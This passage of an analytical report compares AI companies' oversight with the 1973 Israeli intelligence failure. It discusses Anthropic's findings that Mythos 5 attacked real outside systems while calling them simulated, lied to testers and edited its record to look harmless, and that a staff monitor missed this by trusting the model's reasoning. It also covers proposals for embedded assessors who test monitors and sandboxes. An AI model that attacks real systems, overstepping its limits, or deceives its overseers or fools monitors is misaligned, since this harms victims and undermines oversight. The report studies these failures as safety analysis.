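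METR (2026) also searched its own tests and reported on 31 August that it had no evidence of models hacking outsiders. This was only an initial scan, and Anthropic's first search had missed a case.

### How Anthropic's judgment changed

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the models attacked real systems because they mistook them, with some reason, for simulated ones. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

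By September Anthropic had changed its mind and judged that the models had been misaligned in two ways: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. It conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from its run one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is loose because the copies were asked directly, but during the run the model also described the evidence as simulated 72% of the time.

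The researchers then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. It reliably gave up the original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

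The research model was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

In September, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, but this finding covers only its own four incidents. In the British tests, Mythos 5 lied to people and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called that behaviour severe and dishonest. The September finding therefore does not show that Mythos 5 is free of deception.

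### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can examine its account of the worst of the four incidents. It kept the other transcripts private to protect the victims. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend, to study the incidents.

Outsiders could examine the British case more fully because AISI had run the tests on its own systems and held the records. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic thought better training might partly explain this, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious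 because they recognised a test.

In September, Anthropic tested its models in a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to tell from these runs what they would do if they thought the victims were real.

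*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report from AISI (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that doing so would harm real people. Tests of other companies' models gave similar results. The report recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning, which Anthropic had accepted as an excuse in July.

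### Was Anthropic's candour enough?

One can read the episode as a success for self-assessment. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so it could probably have kept quiet, but it published an account of them. Six weeks later it replaced a flattering explanation with a damaging one.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that teach a model to accept failure rather than break the rules. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic usually saw between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. AMAN, by comparison, did not study its own failure until 1998.

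On the less favourable reading, outsiders can judge only what Anthropic chose to publish. They cannot repeat its search of 481 million transcripts, and they have to trust its view of which cases were less serious.

Even an honest search can miss incidents. The large search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a search with an 80% chance of finding any given incident would find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one with a 50% chance would do so about 6% of the time. The result therefore makes a very poor search unlikely, but is quite compatible with one that misses an incident in five. It is even weaker evidence that the search would find other kinds of incidents, since all four came from the same firm's exercises.

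The favourable reading is convincing about the incidents Anthropic reported, but much less convincing about Anthropic's claim that no others were as bad. Anthropic's candour was also partly due to outsiders. It started looking for incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found the fourth because it was preparing records for METR.

### Where the comparison with 1973 holds

Anthropic believed its tests had no internet access, much as Elazar believed the special means were switched on, and neither checked. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test is sealed. It also wants them to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is none.

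A second resemblance is that an assessment explained away the reported facts. Anthropic checked whether an automated monitor it uses on its staff's work with AI would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the record of what had happened, it flagged about 50%. AMAN's review of 5 October 1973 similarly contained a long list of warning signs and a paragraph explaining them away.

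The monitor caught the research model only because the model's reasoning contained an admission of the harm. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. This suggests that a second assessor should see the first assessor's interpretation along with the reports.

Several AMAN officers interpreted the signs correctly, but their superiors overruled them. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had read the transcripts and raised the alarm, so a better channel for dissent would not have helped. The transcripts are more like the NSA's reports in Washington, which few analysts had time to read.

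The Agranat Commission was independent of AMAN and could question Zeira about his decisions, whereas in the September report Anthropic described its own conduct. But Anthropic could halt its tests within a day of starting to look, and the damage was small. Israel had no chance to correct its mistake with so little harm.

The incidents are also more informative than May 1973, when no attack came and Zeira's ability to detect one was not tested. The danger in the 2026 incidents was real, and Anthropic concedes that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added similar situations to those checks but expects that other gaps remain.

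## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's search of its transcripts, but an assessor working at the company with access to the same records could have repeated it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, although OpenAI is giving them much less access than its chief executive promised.

Until then, outside assessors had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Many dangers depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. And a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers,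 wants to do evaluations inside AI companies and so has an interest in the conclusion. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, because the models carried it out during OpenAI's own testing, when no outsider could have been watching them.

### What an embedded assessor would see

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest plan. In an embedded assessment, independent assessors work in the developer's offices with about the same access as the employees who assess the same risks, or as senior alignment researchers. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

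The assessors would get three kinds of access. They could use the company's internal systems, including its monitoring software and the environments in which it trains models, and try to defeat its safeguards. They could interview staff, attend meetings and read internal messages. They could read documents such as test results and incident reports. An assessor could then ask an engineer how a safeguard works, read the company's figures for it and test it directly. The company would have to give the assessor a reason for refusing any request. In 1973, anyone with this kind of access to the special means could have found out that they were switched off.

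Charnock and colleagues would start with three areas:

- **Monitoring of the company's own AI agents.** Assessors would check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how reliably they recognise harmful behaviour, and whether a person sees the warnings in time.
- **Security controls and permissions.** They would find out what an agent can reach if monitoring fails, and try to get out of the restricted environments that are supposed to contain it.
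- **Model alignment.** They would examine versions of a model saved during training, because bad behaviour can appear midway and be invisible in the finished model. They would also judge whether current alignment methods will still work on the models expected in three, six and twelve months.

All three concern the company's own use of AI, which outsiders can currently hardly see. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has tried the second.

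The assessors would work continuously, since a company's systems change too fast for occasional visits. At least every three months, they would publish a detailed report with their evidence and any recommendations the company had not yet carried out. The company could read the report first and remove sensitive information, but it could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. The assessors could say if a removal affected their conclusions. A senior employee would have to answer for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government body if that failed.

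Under these arrangements, employees may tell an assessor in conversation about concerns they have not raised with management. The paper lists this as a risk to developers, but it could be the greatest benefit to the public. By Bar-Joseph's count, five of AMAN's six senior analysts expected war, and ministers had nobody of their own inside AMAN who could have told them so.

### Levels of assurance and rules on independence

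*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 48 authors, had already proposed something broader in January 2026. Outside experts would verify a developer's claims about its safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would also cover misuse, model theft and social harms such as addiction to AI.

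Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which describe how far a reader can trust an audit. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

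To stay independent, auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the companies and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Another body would supervise them and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. To see why this matters, suppose half of all companies have a serious safety problem. An auditor detects the problem in 80% of the companies that have one and wrongly reports a problem in 10% of those that don't. Each company can try several auditors, whose errors are independent, and publish only a favourable report.

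| Auditors the company tries | Chance of a favourable report if it has a serious problem | Chance if it has none | Chance that a company with a favourable report has a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 33% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 47% |

If a company tried ten outside assessors before getting a favourable report, the public would learn almost nothing from that report. Few organizations can do this work today, so a company could hardly try ten, but it could try two or three.

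The two papers support each other less than they seem to, because four people helped write both. Six people who helped write the auditing paper also worked at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which have all since become embedded assessors.

### What has actually started

METR ran the first trials. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Charnock and colleagues consider the first embedded assessment to be a three-week exercise in March, in which one METR employee tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they could not question the model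 involved.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside assessors permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him admitting that however long Anthropic's own reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is weaker than a commitment.

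Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun, and also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models.

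OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assessors' announcements with the account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
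| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The monitoring assessment is agreed only in outline |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |

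These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks it may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

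### What inside access has added so far

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best evidence that inside access can change what the public learns. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

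Anthropic had said in a public report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

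The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters, but omitting the doubt does. Meir's ministers similarly heard that the probability of war was low, but not how many analysts disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version, without which METR could not have compared the two.

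In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents in July. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

### Who can send the assessor away

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to accountants' standard of independence.

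Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because Anthropic can end it by declining to renew an agreement, and a bank cannot remove its examiners that way.

METR has so far behaved better than Gyges's argument would predict. It said that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold and told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence. But Amodei had already publicly warned that AI was speeding up AI research, so the finding was not very unwelcome. A finding that ought to stop a profitable launch would be a harder test of METR's independence.

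METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, so money is a smaller problem than one might expect. But both still depend on the companies for computing power, which can be expensive. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face attack cost about $400,000. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its assessment looks much like contract work.

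OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Publishing a refusal doesn't give Transluce the evidence, but it does keep readers from repeating Elazar's mistake in 1973, when he believed a source had turned up nothing, though in fact nobody was using it.

### Whose evidence the assessor uses

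An assessor inside the company can still repeat the company's mistakes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during its study, so it still relied partly on data the company supplied.

Working on site makes a company's errors easier to find. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and they asked for a fuller set. They also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. Transluce will mostly review tests that OpenAI designed, though it may also run some of its own.

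Assessors who spend months with a company's staff and data may also come to share the company's assumptions, and then their agreement is weaker evidence that the company is right. The same was true of the American agencies that relied on Israel in 1973. Some of the officers who read the Egyptian deployment correctly had never seen the secret documents behind the conception. This is a reason to keep some assessors outside, working only from what they can test themselves.

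OpenAI's rules on conversations seem the worst part of its programme. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Even so, an employee with doubts like those of Yaari, whose superiors reprimanded him for passing on a warning, would have to expect OpenAI to hear about the conversation.

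### What the assessor may publish

Secrecy limits all these arrangements. METR could state its main conclusions, but it reported that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment in interpreting that evidence, as well as its honesty. Under the October agreement, METR may also say whether it considers a removal justified, which should make Anthropic more careful about asking for one.

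Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the case for embedded assessment rests largely on what such models might do before release. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can complain to the committee directly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential condition.

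A confidential report to a board is useful if the board is willing to overrule the company's managers. It doesn't help a government decide whether the company's models are safe enough unless someone gives the government the report. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to regulators in some cases.

### Whether the law should require it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require outside testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, as well as risk assessments and limits on the speed of AI development. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, already covers part of this by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the statute.

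Compulsory access would answer Gyges's strongest objection, because a developer could no longer end an assessment it disliked. It would also help with a problem raised by Charnock and colleagues, that only the companies that accept voluntary assessments risk embarrassment and lawsuits.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading company that could afford auditors more easily than a new competitor could, and a limit on speed might protect its lead. Those are good reasons for lawmakers not to let Anthropic write the rules or choose who enforces them, but weaker reasons to reject outside access, because a law that applied only to the largest developers would expose them to the most scrutiny.

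Sacks suspects Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, while Gyges suspects it of wanting a substitute for regulation. An official body that accredits assessors and assigns them to companies would partly address both complaints.

### The same remedies as in 1974

Most of these ideas have a counterpart in what the Agranat Commission proposed for Israeli intelligence.

| Remedy for AI | Closest Agranat proposal | Main difference |
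|---|---|---|
| A small team with wide access to internal information | An intelligence adviser to the prime minister | The adviser worked for the person making the decision, and the assessors work inside the body they assess |
| Assessors see logs and test results for themselves | Rules on who should receive raw reports | The developer still decides which further requests to grant |
| Several outside organizations | Independent research in the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad | OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions |
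| Attempts to defeat monitors and safeguards | Constant checks on AMAN's assessments, which became the Review Department's job | The assessors' promotion does not depend on the people they criticise |
| Taking concerns to the board | Including contrary opinions in the assessments that AMAN sent out | The concerns may never reach a government |

Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will each assess a different part of OpenAI's work on alignment, so OpenAI will get few competing assessments and the four will rarely be able to contradict one another. Their first assessments also don't cover the risk that people will use the models to make weapons.

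The commission proposed nothing quite like regular public reports, which may be the best of the new ideas. The Review Department could object for years without anyone outside the government knowing, but readers can notice when a quarterly report doesn't appear.

The adviser's post is the least encouraging precedent, because it depended on a prime minister who wanted it and stayed empty after 1977. Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's pilots also last only as long as the companies want them, unless a law like the one Amodei proposes requires them.
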